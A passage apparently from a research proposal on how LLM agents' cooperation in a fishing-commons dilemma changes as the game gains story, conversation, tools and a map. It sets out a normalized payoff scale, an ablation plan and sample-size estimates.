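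| 5 | A free choice of how much to catch, from a stock that regrows |
| 6 | A map on which agents must find the lake and can do other work |

Studies have already run parts of this sequence. GT-HarmBench presented the same games with payoffs alone, with a story and payoffs, and with a story alone. Piatti and colleagues ran GovSim with and without conversation, and Gu and colleagues tested the same five models on original and modified versions of 57 games. Running such steps in sequence with one set of models would show where behaviour changes.

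Keeping the incentives the same is the hardest part, since nobody writes down a payoff table for step 6. Researchers can estimate one with two scripts, a restrained fisher and a greedy one. Let R be what each earns when both are restrained, P what each earns when both are greedy, T what a greedy fisher earns beside a restrained one, and S what the restrained one earns in that case. In step 1 these are 2, 1, 3 and 0, so the temptation T − R, the gain from cooperation R − P and the sucker's loss P − S all equal 1. At each later step, the designers could adjust prices or regrowth until the three gaps are again roughly equal. An average payoff of x then becomes

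(x − P)/(R − P)

and 0 and 1 mean the same thing at every step.

Every step should use the scaffold that step 6 needs, even though most of its tools will be idle in step 1. Otherwise, the effect of a change in memory or prompting could be mistaken for an effect of richness. The partners should also stay the same across steps, which is easiest if they are scripts and a few frozen models. At each step, the agents in some runs should be told to preserve the stock. An agent that still fails lacks the ability, so its ordinary score at that step is weak evidence of whether it is willing to cooperate.

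Adding features in a single order can give misleading results, because conversation might matter only once there is a story to talk about. Testing every combination of the five additions would take 2⁵ = 32 conditions. Running the six steps and then removing each addition in turn from the full version would take at most ten. Detecting a change of 0.2 on the common scale takes about 25 runs per condition if the standard deviation between runs is 0.25, according to the sample size formula in the previous section. Testing ten models in ten conditions would then take 2,500 runs, and the later steps would probably need more because their runs vary more.

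Ten models would still be too few to estimate precisely how well the rankings at steps 1 and 6 correlate. But each model serves as its own control, so the study could estimate fairly well how much each addition changes a given model's cooperation. Results without conversation would still be a useful guide to how the models rank with it if conversation raised all ten scores by similar amounts, but not if it raised some and lowered others.

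The common scale may also stop being valid. In step 6, agents might give up fishing and earn more by trading, and then neither script would describe the best or worst they can do. Scores above 1 would be a sign of this, and from that step on the researchers could compare only the direction of effects.
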